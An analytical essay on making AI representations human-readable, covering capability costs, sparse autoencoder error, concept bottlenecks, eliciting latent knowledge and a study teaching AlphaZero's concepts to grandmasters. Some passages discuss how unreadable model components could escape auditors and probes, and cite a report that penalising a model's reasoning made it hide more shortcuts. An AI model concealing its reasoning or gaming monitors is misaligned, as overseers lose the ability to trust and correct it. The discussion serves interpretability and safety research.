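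Aligning a network's representations with human ones does not determine its objective. Engineers could train a Go network to treat two positions as similar when professionals do, while self-play still rewarded it only for winning. The network might then organise positions by territory, influence and the safety of groups, yet choose moves that no professional would consider. Conversely, a network can predict human moves using patterns that no player would recognise. Maia, which was trained to imitate human chess players, could therefore do so perfectly and still be uninterpretable.

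Researchers could directly test whether imposing human structure weakens a program like AlphaZero by training several copies through self-play, each under a different amount of pressure to match strong players' similarity judgments. They would then measure each copy's rating and how well grandmasters could interpret its features. If ratings fell steadily as the features became easier to interpret, human structure would be displacing something the program needed. If ratings did not fall under moderate pressure, either familiar concepts were enough or unfamiliar ones had survived outside the part of the network aligned with human judgments. Probing the rest of the network could help distinguish these explanations.

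Collecting the judgments would be hard in practice. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* notes that the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of items. A thousand chess positions make 499,500 pairs, and only strong players could judge them. Using a model as a stand-in for people, as AligNet does, would help, but the model would first have to learn from experts.

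### Who would pay for readable models

Even a moderate loss of capability could decide whether anyone uses human-aligned models, because developers lose customers to more accurate rivals. The extra training is a smaller concern. The Max Planck Society describes the computation AligNet needs as minimal, and NIGHTS has only about 20,000 sets of pictures. The developer bears the loss from worse performance, but some of the benefit goes to other people. If readable reasons prevent an accident, the people who would have been harmed benefit without having bought anything. A developer who counts only its own returns will therefore accept a smaller loss of capability than would be best for everyone.

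A customer's break-even point is easier to estimate. Let e be the share of cases that an ordinary model gets wrong and e′ the larger share that the human-aligned one gets wrong. Suppose users can correct a share c of the aligned model's mistakes because they can read its reasons, and none of the ordinary model's. The aligned model then leaves fewer mistakes uncorrected if

c > 1 − e/e′

For the aligned DINOv2, e is 16% and e′ is 23%, so users would have to catch at least 30% of its mistakes. For DINOv3, whose accuracy is almost the same as DINOv2's, the figure is under 1%. The clicking test doesn't measure c, because someone who can point to where a feature appears may still not notice that the model relied on the wrong one. The estimate also leaves out checking time and the correct answers that users might overrule.

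For some jobs, c is zero. When a model sorts millions of photographs, nobody reads the reasons behind each label, so the developer would have no reason to accept any loss. A hospital where a doctor reviews every case might accept a substantial loss, especially if the law or its insurer required reasons a doctor could check.

It also matters whether the alternative to the model is a person or another model. AlphaGo Master would have been an excellent choice for playing professionals but a terrible one for playing AlphaGo Zero. A clinic that replaces unaided human judgment with a readable model can gain even if the model falls well short of the best available. A trading firm with the same shortfall would lose out to rivals that use the best model.

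Developers of general-purpose models are closer to the trading firm. Their loss can be expressed as a delay. If scores on some test rise by ten points a year and human alignment lowers them by five, the developer is six months behind (these numbers are also invented). Developers have no fixed percentage loss at which they refuse. A firm with a comfortable lead might accept a six-month delay, while a firm level with its rivals probably wouldn't unless regulators imposed the same constraint on all of them.

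For language models, the results of 2025 and 2026 give only partial answers. Madsen and colleagues' Steerling-8B, for example, has an "unknown" part alongside its named concepts. Good benchmark scores for such a model would show that its design is usable, but not how much performance it would lose by relying on the named concepts alone, since the unknown part may account for much of the score. Measuring that loss would require restricting the model to its named concepts and comparing it with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text.

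The 2025 version of the AligNet study tested two Google models that handle both text and pictures, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both matched human similarity judgments about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better, but much less well than the AligNet models. Muttenthaler and colleagues expect language models to have a similar weakness, because their training mostly teaches them to separate likely words from each other and little about how broader groups of meanings relate. They suggest that alignment might help language models too. If it helped them as it helped vision models, developers would have a commercial reason to adopt it, at least up to the point where it began to reduce performance.

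## What the unaligned remainder does to the safety case

A developer who doesn't want to give up performance can align part of a model's representations with human concepts and leave the rest unaligned. A safety case is the argument, with its evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The unaligned remainder weakens some parts of that argument much more than others, so whether it is acceptable depends on what the developer needs to show.

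### Three claims about safety

The most modest claim in a safety case is that the developer can spot a known danger. For example, a lab might want an alarm whenever its model represents deceiving the person it is talking to. That takes one concept, which people already have, and a probe that detects it reliably. The unaligned remainder matters little when the alarm goes off. If the probe fires on a message to a customer, somebody should look at the message, whatever else the model is computing. If the model was only quoting a fraudster's email, the check wastes a few minutes of someone's time.

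Certifying that no danger is present is much harder, because it requires a claim about everything the model computes. As with the chess probes, failing to find a concept doesn't show that it is absent, and the danger might be something for which nobody has built a probe.

The developer might also want to claim that a plan is good even though people can't grasp its point. Suppose a model proposes a new way to run a power grid, and the plan looks like a mistake to engineers, as move 37 did to professional Go players. The engineers can read the parts of the plan that use their own concepts, but those may be the parts that make it look wrong. Go players could wait a few hours to see who won, but the engineers can't just try the plan, because it might cause the blackout they want to avoid. A probe might help indirectly, since nobody should adopt a plan that the model itself represents as causing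 a blackout. But a model with no intention to deceive can still be wrong about the grid.

### Two bits

Even a small remainder can affect a model's decisions. Suppose a model approves or refuses payments based on two bits, A and R. A is readable, and is 1 if the invoice matches an earlier order. R is in the remainder, and nobody knows what it represents. The model approves a payment when exactly one of the two bits is 1, a rule called exclusive or, written A xor R.

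| Readable bit A | Unreadable bit R | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | refuse |

If the four cases are equally common, the model approves half the payments with A = 1 and half the payments with A = 0. An auditor who reads only A therefore learns nothing about the decision, although A is one of the two variables the model used. In the notation for the two limits, I(Y; A) is zero and I(Y; R | A) is one bit.

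Reading A could even make the auditor worse off. If R were 0 in every case the auditor checked, the model would seem to follow a sensible rule, approving invoices that match an order. But when R is 1, the model does the reverse.

Even a much smaller remainder can prevent an auditor from predicting the model's answer. Suppose the model computes a yes-or-no answer from 999 readable bits, then flips it whenever R is 1. The auditor can read 99.9% of the representation, but if R is 1 half the time, independently of the readable bits, the auditor's prediction is no better than chance.

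Exclusive or is the worst case for an auditor who can read A but not R. If the model approved only when both bits were 1, reading A = 0 would be enough to determine the decision, and the auditor would completely understand half the decisions. If the model added up evidence, the remainder would matter only when it outweighed the rest. Any network with a hidden layer can learn a rule like A xor R, but there is no particular reason to think that trained networks use one for most decisions. So the share of a representation that people can read barely constrains the share of decisions they can explain, which depends on how the model combines the readable part with the remainder and on how close each decision is.

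### What sparse autoencoders leave out

In a model not designed to be interpretable, the most direct measure of a remainder is a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error, the part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined this error in Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Some of the error seems to come from rare features that the dictionary had no room for, which a bigger dictionary would eventually capture. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts the error from the original activation, and it accounted for about half of the error, though the figure ranged from 15% to 72% between autoencoders. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the rest stayed roughly the same size as the dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features stayed the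 same. Larger autoencoders also mostly had high error on the same passages of text as smaller ones. If those trends continue, no dictionary of this type will be big enough to remove the error.

Engels and colleagues then trained new autoencoders on the two halves separately. The one trained on the less predictable half left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable half. Its features were also about five percentage points less interpretable in an automated test of how well a language model's description of a feature predicts where it will be active. They infer that the less predictable half contains fewer undiscovered features.

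This makes the autoencoder's reconstruction error unlikely to contain superhuman concepts, at least of the kind that a single direction can represent. The error may reflect concepts with a curved shape, or a side effect of how autoencoders work. But the error isn't the whole remainder, because a dictionary can also contain a feature that matches no human concept. The autoencoder will rebuild that part of the activation perfectly, even though people still can't interpret it.

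Engels and colleagues also measured how much the error affects the model's output. They replaced the model's activations with the rebuilt ones, which made its next-word predictions worse, and then added back one half of the error at a time. Each half restored the predictions roughly in proportion to its size. This is mildly reassuring because it gives no sign that a tiny error has a disproportionate effect. But the result is an average over ordinary text, and it would hardly change if a model relied on something like R in one conversation out of ten thousand.

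The share of an activation that an autoencoder explains can also be badly misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that many language models produce a few enormous values that depend little on the text. In the middle layers of the ten models they tested, these put between 70% and 99.9% of all the variation in the activations along a single direction. An autoencoder rebuilds that direction almost perfectly, so its overall score looks excellent however badly it does elsewhere. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variation, then

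unexplained share overall ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share outside the dominant direction

In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, about 0.11% of the variation lies outside the dominant direction. The autoencoder left 33% of that unexplained, but it still explained 99.96% of the variation overall, because 0.33 × 0.0011 is about 0.0004. That 0.11% presumably contains nearly all the information about what the text says.

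Delisle and Tan also ranked features by how much worse the model's predictions became without each one, then retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. In the five worst-affected models, between 44 and 48 of the top 50 features failed to reappear, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. A safety team monitoring the most influential features in those models would mostly have been watching features specific to one training run. The Gemma models, where the dominant direction was weakest, did not have this problem.

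The proposed remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features then reappeared. The remedy did much less to reduce the error itself. Outside the dominant direction, the error fell by about a third in Qwen and by less than 5% in the other models.

### Models with a free channel

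Designers who build named concepts into a model can decide where the remainder goes. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) traces the use of a free channel beside the concepts to work by Mahinpei and colleagues in 2021. Shang and colleagues later tried to attach further human concepts to whatever the channel carried. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) switches the entire channel off at random during training, which encourages the network to use it only where the named concepts fall short. In its tests, the channel mainly helped with categories that the concepts couldn't distinguish. A user can also switch the channel off permanently, but the answers become less accurate.

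A free channel makes corrections less reliable. If a radiologist deletes a bone spur that the network wrongly detected, most designs leave the channel at its old value, which may still reflect the spur. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* deals with this by learning how the concepts and the channel vary together, so that correcting a concept also adjusts the channel.

Steerling-8B, a language model with more than 33,000 named concepts, has a design that is unusually easy to audit. Madsen and colleagues built it so that the score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts, and a leftover. Guide Labs' announcement of the model, *Steerling-8B*, reports that over 84% of the score passes through the concept module rather than the leftover. But the module appears to include the unnamed concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering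 Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* counts about 100,000 of them, and the company interprets each one by looking at the words most closely associated with it. The share that comes from concepts people chose and named is therefore probably well below 84%.

Even if people could read the entire 84%, the leftover could still decide some answers. Here are invented scores for two possible words:

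| Source of the score | "approve" | "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| Leftover | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Total | 9.4 | 9.8 |

The concepts supply 89% of the score for "approve" and 84% of the score for "refuse". Alone, they would have produced "approve", but the leftover changes the output to "refuse". Because the sum is exact, anyone can check whether the leftover changed the choice by seeing which word would have won without it. This check covers only the last step, and the large transformer that determines which concepts activate is as opaque as any other.

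Information can also leak through the named concepts, as in the bone-spur example. Debot and Marra acknowledge in a footnote that treating the named concepts as interpretable assumes somebody has already prevented this. Their measure of reliance on the free channel can't detect such leakage, since a network that ignored the channel and encoded everything in the value for "bone spurs" would get a perfect score. A developer would have to test for leakage separately, for example by reducing each concept's value to yes or no and checking whether the network's answers change.

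### Concept frustration

These measurements show how large the remainder is, but not whether it contains a concept people lack. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect such a concept from the disturbance it causes among the concepts people have.

Their example is a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects that getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. But the Earth is round, and a traveller who goes down towards its centre gets closer to both. Without the concept of depth, the traveller can't make sense of how the two distances sometimes change.

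To look for this in a network, Parisini and colleagues compare directions. They take the directions for two named concepts and a third direction from a sparse autoencoder, which nobody has named. Call the similarity between the two named concepts Z, and their similarities to the unnamed feature S₁ and S₂. The three are frustrated if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

Suppose the distances to the two poles have a similarity of −0.4, and each has a similarity of −0.5 to depth. The product of the two similarities to depth, S₁ × S₂, is +0.25. Two features that are both negatively similar to depth would normally be positively similar to each other, but these are negatively similar, so the three are frustrated, with a strength of 0.25. The score for a pair of concepts is the largest such product over all the unnamed features.

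Parisini and colleagues describe frustration as a contradiction, which is a little strong, because three quantities can each be negatively related to the other two without inconsistency. Frustration is better seen as a hint that a two-concept account is too simple.

Similarity between directions revealed frustration when each direction was weighted by how strongly a small step along it would change an ordinary network's answer, averaged over inputs on which the network is undecided. Unweighted similarity did not reveal it. The averaging is essential because at a single input only one direction matters by this measure, and concepts compared along one line can never form a frustrated triple. In 50 simulations of a navigation task, the weighted score was higher on a round Earth than on a flat one (p = 0.005), while the unweighted score did not reliably differ (p = 0.12). In 600 further synthetic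 datasets, frustration made networks restricted to the named concepts less accurate and worse at predicting those concepts. An unrestricted network did about as well with frustration as with an unknown concept that was compatible with the known ones.

They also tried two real tasks. The first was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. Positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but sentiment intensity rises with both, so the three concepts form a frustrated triple. The second was telling gulls from terns by white upperparts, a gull-like shape and a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, networks with only two of the three concepts were more frustrated than networks with all three.

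The evidence from the real tasks is thin. The p-value for each was 0.0488, just under the usual threshold, and it comes from ten overlapping splits of a single dataset. The researchers also knew the missing concept in advance and chose triples they expected to be frustrated. They showed that the score falls when you supply the missing concept, but nobody has yet used a high score to discover a concept that people lacked. The score could still be a useful lead, because it is tied to a particular unnamed feature that researchers could study first when they look for something to teach people.

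The method can't find a missing concept that is unrelated to the known ones. In the payment model, A and R vary independently, so the similarity between them should be about zero, and so should the frustration. The test would find nothing wrong even if every decision the model made depended on R. Parisini and colleagues' theory allows for this case. Their formula for the best accuracy achievable with the known concepts includes a term for unknown information that those concepts can't recover at all, and frustration doesn't change that term. A low frustration score therefore doesn't show that the known concepts are complete, though a high one is a reason to look for a missing concept.

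### What partial reading is good for

A developer can reasonably defend a partly readable model by arguing that the dangers people most want to detect are largely human concepts. People have words for deceiving a customer, stealing a password or making a poison because people do these things to one another. Even if a model pursued such a goal by means nobody understood, just as AlphaGo played a baffling move to achieve the familiar goal of winning, a probe for the goal could still detect it.

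Probing a model for every danger on a list covers a lot of what worries people, but it can miss dangers nobody thought to list. When chemists introduced CFC refrigerants around 1930, they tested for the dangers they knew, such as fire and poisoning, and the gases passed. Nobody had thought of damage to the ozone layer.

Partial reading should also be better than no reading, but how much better depends on how many harmful plans a probe catches. Suppose that 2% of a model's plans are harmful in some known way, and that a probe flags 80% of those and 5% of the others. If the probe doesn't flag a plan, the chance that the plan is harmful falls from 2% to about 0.4%. If the probe catches only 20% of harmful plans, the chance falls to about 1.7%, which is little help. A developer can estimate the catch rate by planting harmful plans and counting how many the probe flags, but the planted plans will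 be ones that people thought of. The estimate may not hold for harms that the model represents in its own way, and a developer who forgets this could end up checking plans less carefully than before.

The defence is strongest on measuring the remainder's influence, because this doesn't require anyone to understand the remainder. Replacing R with a random bit in the payment model changes half of its decisions, which shows how much the model depends on R, even though reading A gave no sign of this. Debot and Marra found that training can sometimes reduce this influence with little loss of accuracy. In a task where a network judged from a photograph whether a celebrity looked young, a penalty on using the free channel lowered accuracy from 84.94% to 84.75%, and the largest weights moved from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. However, people had supplied the labels, so the network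 had no superhuman ability that the penalty could have removed.

The number of test inputs limits what a developer could certify with such a test. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a measured rate can be from the true one. With 1,000 test inputs, it puts the true rate within about 4.3 percentage points of the measured one, with 95% confidence. (Their worked example gives two points, which would take about 4,600 inputs.) Even if removing the remainder changed no decisions across 10,000 inputs, the true rate of changed decisions could still be as high as about 0.03%, which is 300 a day for a system that makes a million decisions a day.

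These bounds also assume that future inputs resemble the test inputs. That may be reasonable for a hospital that grades the same type of x-ray every day, where a removal test could support a real certificate. It is a poor assumption for a general-purpose assistant, which people can ask anything, and a worse one if the remainder matters mainly in unusual situations. A developer could leave the remainder switched off wherever a mistake would be serious, but the capability limit would then apply in those uses.

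A readable part of a model can also become less informative if developers train the model to make that part look good. A loose analogy comes from a Google safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a small training run that penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning, the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

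### Eliciting latent knowledge

The defence assumes that when a probe finds "deception" in a model, it has found what people mean by the word. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) explained why this assumption could fail. It called the problem "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to report what it has represented internally.

In ARC's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch the vault through a camera. The system contains a model that predicts what the camera will show. Somebody might steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so the picture stays the same. A good enough predictor would have to represent the tampering, so it would contain the information that the diamond is gone. The people would like to train a second component, a reporter, that reads the predictor's activations and answers "Is the diamond still there?"

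People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. On those cases, a reporter that translates the predictor's picture of the world into an answer about the diamond would do no better than one that works out what a person looking at the camera would say. The two disagree only when the camera footage is misleading. People can't label those cases, so the training data doesn't favour the first reporter, which is the one they want.

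A probe can also be limited by the judgment of the people who label its training data. If people label a thousand conversations as deceptive or honest, a probe trained on them may learn to detect deception, or it may learn to detect what people would judge to be deceptive. In the second case, it detects clumsy deception more reliably than deception that fools people.

There is reason to expect models to represent the human version of a concept, because a model that learns from human writing has to predict what people will write, mistakes included. Someone who accepts a forged banknote will write that a customer paid in cash, so representing what people take for money helps predict that sentence more than representing what a bank would accept. The model may represent both, and finding a familiar concept inside it isn't enough to tell which one you have found. It is also unclear what the ideal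 version of a concept would be. You could define real money, or real deception, as whatever people would conclude it is after unlimited study, but they might never agree.

A model may also have no concept that corresponds to the question. A predictor could in principle simulate the vault molecule by molecule, with nothing that stands for "the diamond". Understanding the question wouldn't help it much, because it would still have to search the simulation for the diamond, which its training never required. In terms of the two overlapping circles, the concept people want to read would be in H−M. So even if the important dangers are human concepts, people can read them from the model only if the model has them too.

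Two considerations make this less bleak. First, if Wentworth is right that the world largely determines which summaries are useful, a strong model will have a concept of the diamond, because so much else depends on where the diamond is. Second, people sometimes find out later that a camera fooled them. If a reporter had said "gone" while everyone still believed the picture, that would have shown that it wasn't just repeating human opinion. A large enough collection of such cases could help separate the two reporters. But the collection would include only errors that people could eventually discover, and a strong model might cause errors of a different sort.

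The problem is worse for the power grid, where the engineers ask the reporter whether the plan will keep the grid stable. A reporter that had learned to predict human opinion would give the answer the engineers would reach after studying the plan, and they are asking because they don't trust that answer. They could try the plan on a small part of the grid, where a failure would do little harm, or try to learn the concept behind it.

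## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Engineers who can't judge a model's plan could try to learn the concept behind it. Chess is a good place to test this because mistakes harm nobody. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero's network that seemed to be missing from human games, screened them, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

The forum post *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero* connects the chess study's method to work by Collin Burns and colleagues, who found, without human labels, directions in a language model that correlate with truth. Burns has argued that such methods should still work on superhuman systems. In the chess study, AlphaZero's own search supplies the labels.

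### From a search to a direction

AlphaZero's search builds a tree of possible continuations from the moves its network proposes. For each branch, it records the number of visits and an estimate of how good the resulting positions are. The tree therefore contains the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and many lines that it rated worse.

Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept might explain the preference. The better line may increase something, such as the activity of a player's pieces, or avoid something, such as the loss of a piece. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between those could be arbitrary. For the rest, they solved an optimisation problem:

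minimise ‖v‖₁ so that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations at one layer for the position t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the list for the worse line at the same depth. The candidate concept v gives each activation a weight, and the weighted sum v·z is a score for how strongly the position shows the concept. The preferred line must score at least as high as the worse one at every depth. If the preferred line avoids the concept, the inequality is reversed.

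The expression ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights with their signs ignored. Keeping it small pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the concept uses few activations. This expresses mathematically the requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant.

Suppose a layer had only three activations. Over two steps, the preferred line gives (2, 1, 0.5) and (3, 1, 0), and the worse line gives (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 0.5). The weights (1, 0, 0) work because the preferred line scores 2 and 3, while the worse line scores 1 at both steps. Read literally, the method also allows the weights (0, 0, 0), since every score is then zero and the sum of the absolute weights could not be smaller. A usable version therefore needs a minimum gap between the scores. With a gap of 1, (1, 0, 0) is the solution with the smallest sum.

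The layers that mattered most in the study have 16,384 activations each, and a few lines of play supply far fewer constraints. Some direction will therefore nearly always separate a good line from a bad one, even if the difference is an accident of one position. Schut and colleagues reduced this risk by adding worse lines that branch off at later moves and requiring the same v to favour the preferred line over all of them. They also checked that the method could recover known concepts from labelled positions. They still expected many of the directions to represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so they relied mainly on the screening to remove these.

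### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

To decide which layers to search, they compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. They ran 17,184 positions from each set through the network and measured the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions the activations cover. For example, if the activations for every position were a mixture of the same two patterns, the rank would be 2.

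| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, the end of the network's main trunk, AlphaZero's games cover 412 more dimensions than human games, a difference of about 5%. At layer 23, which helps choose the move, they cover 227 more. Schut and colleagues searched these two layers for concepts, and they informally treat the number of dimensions, or rank, as a proxy for the number of concepts.

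The number of directions the activations spread over is a loose proxy for superhuman knowledge. AlphaZero's games reach positions that rarely occur in human games, and unusual positions may spread the activations over more directions regardless of the quality of play. Games between weak programs that make odd moves might have the same effect without reflecting superhuman knowledge. The network also learned from its own games, so it may draw finer distinctions among the positions that came up most often in training.

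Schut and colleagues reject the idea that AlphaZero's games are simply more varied than human games, because AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank at the input. But both input ranks are close to 736, the number of ways to place one of the twelve kinds of piece on a square it can legally occupy. Almost any large collection of games would probably have about the same input rank, so the comparison was unlikely to reveal greater variety.

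### What the filters removed

The researchers searched for concepts mainly in positions from AlphaZero's games where a slightly earlier version preferred a different move. The two versions differed by 75 Elo points, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the other. The researchers hoped these positions would contain concepts AlphaZero had learned late in training.

Each candidate then had to be teachable to another network. Schut and colleagues collected the candidate's prototypes, which are other positions where the same weights v favour AlphaZero's preferred line at every step. They wanted a student that could play chess but lacked the concept, so they took an earlier copy of AlphaZero, the latest one whose top move matched the final network's on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student on some of the prototypes until its move probabilities resembled the final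 network's, then tested it on the others.

The 20% requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates, apparently because the researchers found no suitable earlier copy that disagreed with the final network often enough for those candidates. Many of the discarded directions may be ideas that AlphaZero picked up early. Others may just pick out ordinary positions in which the earlier copies already played the same moves. The figure doesn't measure the share of AlphaZero's concepts that nobody can teach, since it doesn't count students that tried to learn and failed, and it involves no human players.

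The requirement also doesn't prove that a student lacked the concept. Two moves can be about equally good, or the student may have misjudged those positions for some other reason.

Student networks that studied a concept's prototypes improved much more on that concept's positions than those that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student played the concept's positions as well as AlphaZero would have after 10,000 to 250,000 further steps of ordinary training. But the students that studied prototypes also improved more on random positions, so they learned some general chess along with the concept.

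Next came a test of novelty. From each set of games, the researchers took k directions and measured how well a weighted sum of them could rebuild the candidate v:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

If the error is 0.50 with directions from human games and 0.45 with directions from AlphaZero's games, the novelty is 0.05. A candidate passed if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every value of k that the researchers tried. The novelty test removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of 10,000 candidates, the 20% requirement would leave 240, and the novelty test would then leave 175.

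A candidate concept can pass the novelty test without being new to people. The researchers looked for candidates in AlphaZero's own games, and a direction fitted to positions from those games will tend to be easier to rebuild from them than from grandmasters' games, whatever it represents. Running familiar concepts through the same procedure, starting from the same games, would show how many of them pass too. The test also covers only what grandmasters have played, and a player may understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it.

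### Four players and 13 concepts

The journal article does not name the players. A chess blogger's post on Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, identifies them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had worked on the earlier study that probed AlphaZero for human concepts, so at least one participant already knew AlphaZero's style of play well.

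In phase 1, each grandmaster gave the move they would play in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. In phase 3, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between phases 1 and 3 at random and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. Each player received a different set of concepts, because the researchers couldn't predict which ones people would be able to learn and wanted to try as many as possible.

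| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved. The fourth player's score rose from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15, a gain of 9 percentage points, although the journal's table gives it as 6%. Of the 13 concepts, players improved on eight, did equally well on three and did worse on two. Each concept was tested on only one player, so a poor result could mean that the concept was hard to learn or that the player had a bad day.

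### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

The best-explained puzzle comes from early in a game, when White must choose where to develop a bishop. The grandmaster put it on e3, following the usual advice to bring pieces out and control the centre. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, to g5. Black can attack it there by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3, where the grandmaster had put it.

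White has lost no time by this, because each side has spent one extra move. The position is the same as the grandmaster's, except that one of Black's pawns, next to where the king will shelter, is one square further forward.

A few moves later, who is winning depends on that pawn. The two sides exchange knights in the centre, White's queen captures a pawn there, and Black moves a knight aside so that the bishop behind it attacks the queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. On the scale that beginners learn, White has given up a queen, worth nine points, for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, worth seven. According to AlphaZero's calculations, White is still better, because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king vulnerable. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose.

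*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* also gives a more ordinary reason for the bishop move. In other lines Black wants to advance a pawn to f5, which is less effective with a pawn on h6. A strong player could therefore approve of the bishop move without seeing the queen sacrifice.

### The standard error

Schut and colleagues report that players solved on average 0.85 more puzzles per concept in phase 3, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error measures how far an average might be from the true value by chance. A gain seven times its standard error would be very strong evidence of improvement, but 0.12 can't be right if it is the standard error of the average over the 13 concepts.

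The total rose from 13 puzzles to 24, so the changes for the 13 concepts must add up to 11, and 11/13 is indeed 0.85. Each change is a whole number. Eight are positive, three are zero and two are negative. The least spread-out set that fits has two concepts at −1, three at 0, three at +1 and five at +2. The squares of these changes add up to 25, so

variance = (25 − 13 × 0.846²) / 12 ≈ 1.31

standard error = √(1.31 / 13) ≈ 0.32

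Any other set of changes that fits the published counts gives a larger standard error. Somebody may have left out the final square root, since 0.12 is the square of about 0.35, but that is a guess. The researchers withheld individual answers to protect the players' privacy, so outsiders can't check this explanation.

The average gain is about 2.7 times its standard error of 0.32. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.02 at best, and the plausible range for the average gain is about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles out of four. A cruder test that counts only the direction of each change, eight up and two down, gives a p-value of 0.11. The players probably improved, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests, and it doesn't show why they improved.

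### Other reasons for the improvement

The study had no control group of grandmasters who saw AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues ran this comparison on the student networks, but not on the grandmasters, whose time was scarce. Without that control group, we can't distinguish learning a particular concept from getting used to AlphaZero's puzzles in general.

After seeing a dozen solutions in which a quiet, odd-looking move beat the natural one, a grandmaster might simply start to distrust natural moves. Schut and colleagues call this possibility priming and argue that top players are less susceptible to it because they already look for nonobvious ideas. Their argument is reasonable, but these players had missed three-quarters of AlphaZero's moves in phase 1, so they had plenty of room to become more suspicious of natural moves.

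The choice of puzzles also meant that players could score better just by distrusting the natural move. The 20% requirement kept only concepts whose prototypes an earlier AlphaZero mostly played differently, so an unexpected answer was often the right one. Mixing in similar-looking positions where the natural move is best would help distinguish players who had learned the concept from those who had only become suspicious, since the latter would get these positions wrong. Players also weren't told which puzzles belonged together, which made it easier to pick up a general distrust of natural moves than to sort 12 solved positions into three separate ideas.

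Only AlphaZero's move was marked correct, so a player who chose a move nearly as good got no credit. The gain may therefore partly reflect better imitation of AlphaZero's choices rather than better chess. The researchers could have used another strong engine to measure how much worse each player's move was than the best one available.

The chess blogger suspects that grandmasters often recognize the concept in the position but reject the right move because they miss something deep in the variations. AlphaZero's advantage would then come from better calculation, the source of superhuman ability that Schut and colleagues set aside. This convincingly explains the failures in phase 1, since the bishop move depends partly on seeing that a queen sacrifice works. It explains the gains less well, because studying a few solutions won't make a grandmaster calculate much further. Seeing the solutions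 might, however, lead players to spend time on lines they would normally dismiss, which would again be priming.

A study would have to be much bigger to settle this. If players who saw unrelated solutions improved from 25% to 36%, half the observed gain, researchers would need about 310 answers per group for the usual 80% chance of distinguishing 36% from 47%. With 12 new puzzles per player, each group would need 26 grandmasters, or more if answers from the same player are correlated.

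Even if players learned all eight concepts on which they improved, we couldn't conclude that people can learn most of what AlphaZero has learned. The method could only find concepts that correspond to a single sparse direction, and from these the researchers selected ones that were easy to teach, meaning that another network had learned them from a small number of examples. The success rate of eight out of 13 applies only to these selected concepts.

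### New concepts or new combinations

The players found AlphaZero's moves unfamiliar. They called some "something new" and found the puzzles very complicated. Even after seeing AlphaZero's solutions, they described an idea as "hard to spot". Schut and colleagues say that the concepts often combine known chess ideas in ways that go against the usual principles.

The bishop puzzle fits that description. Players often provoke a pawn move to create a weakness, and they know that a queen can be worth giving up, but they had not connected the two in this type of position. A new combination counts as a new concept only if it is reusable, so it matters whether the concept's other prototypes involve the same idea.

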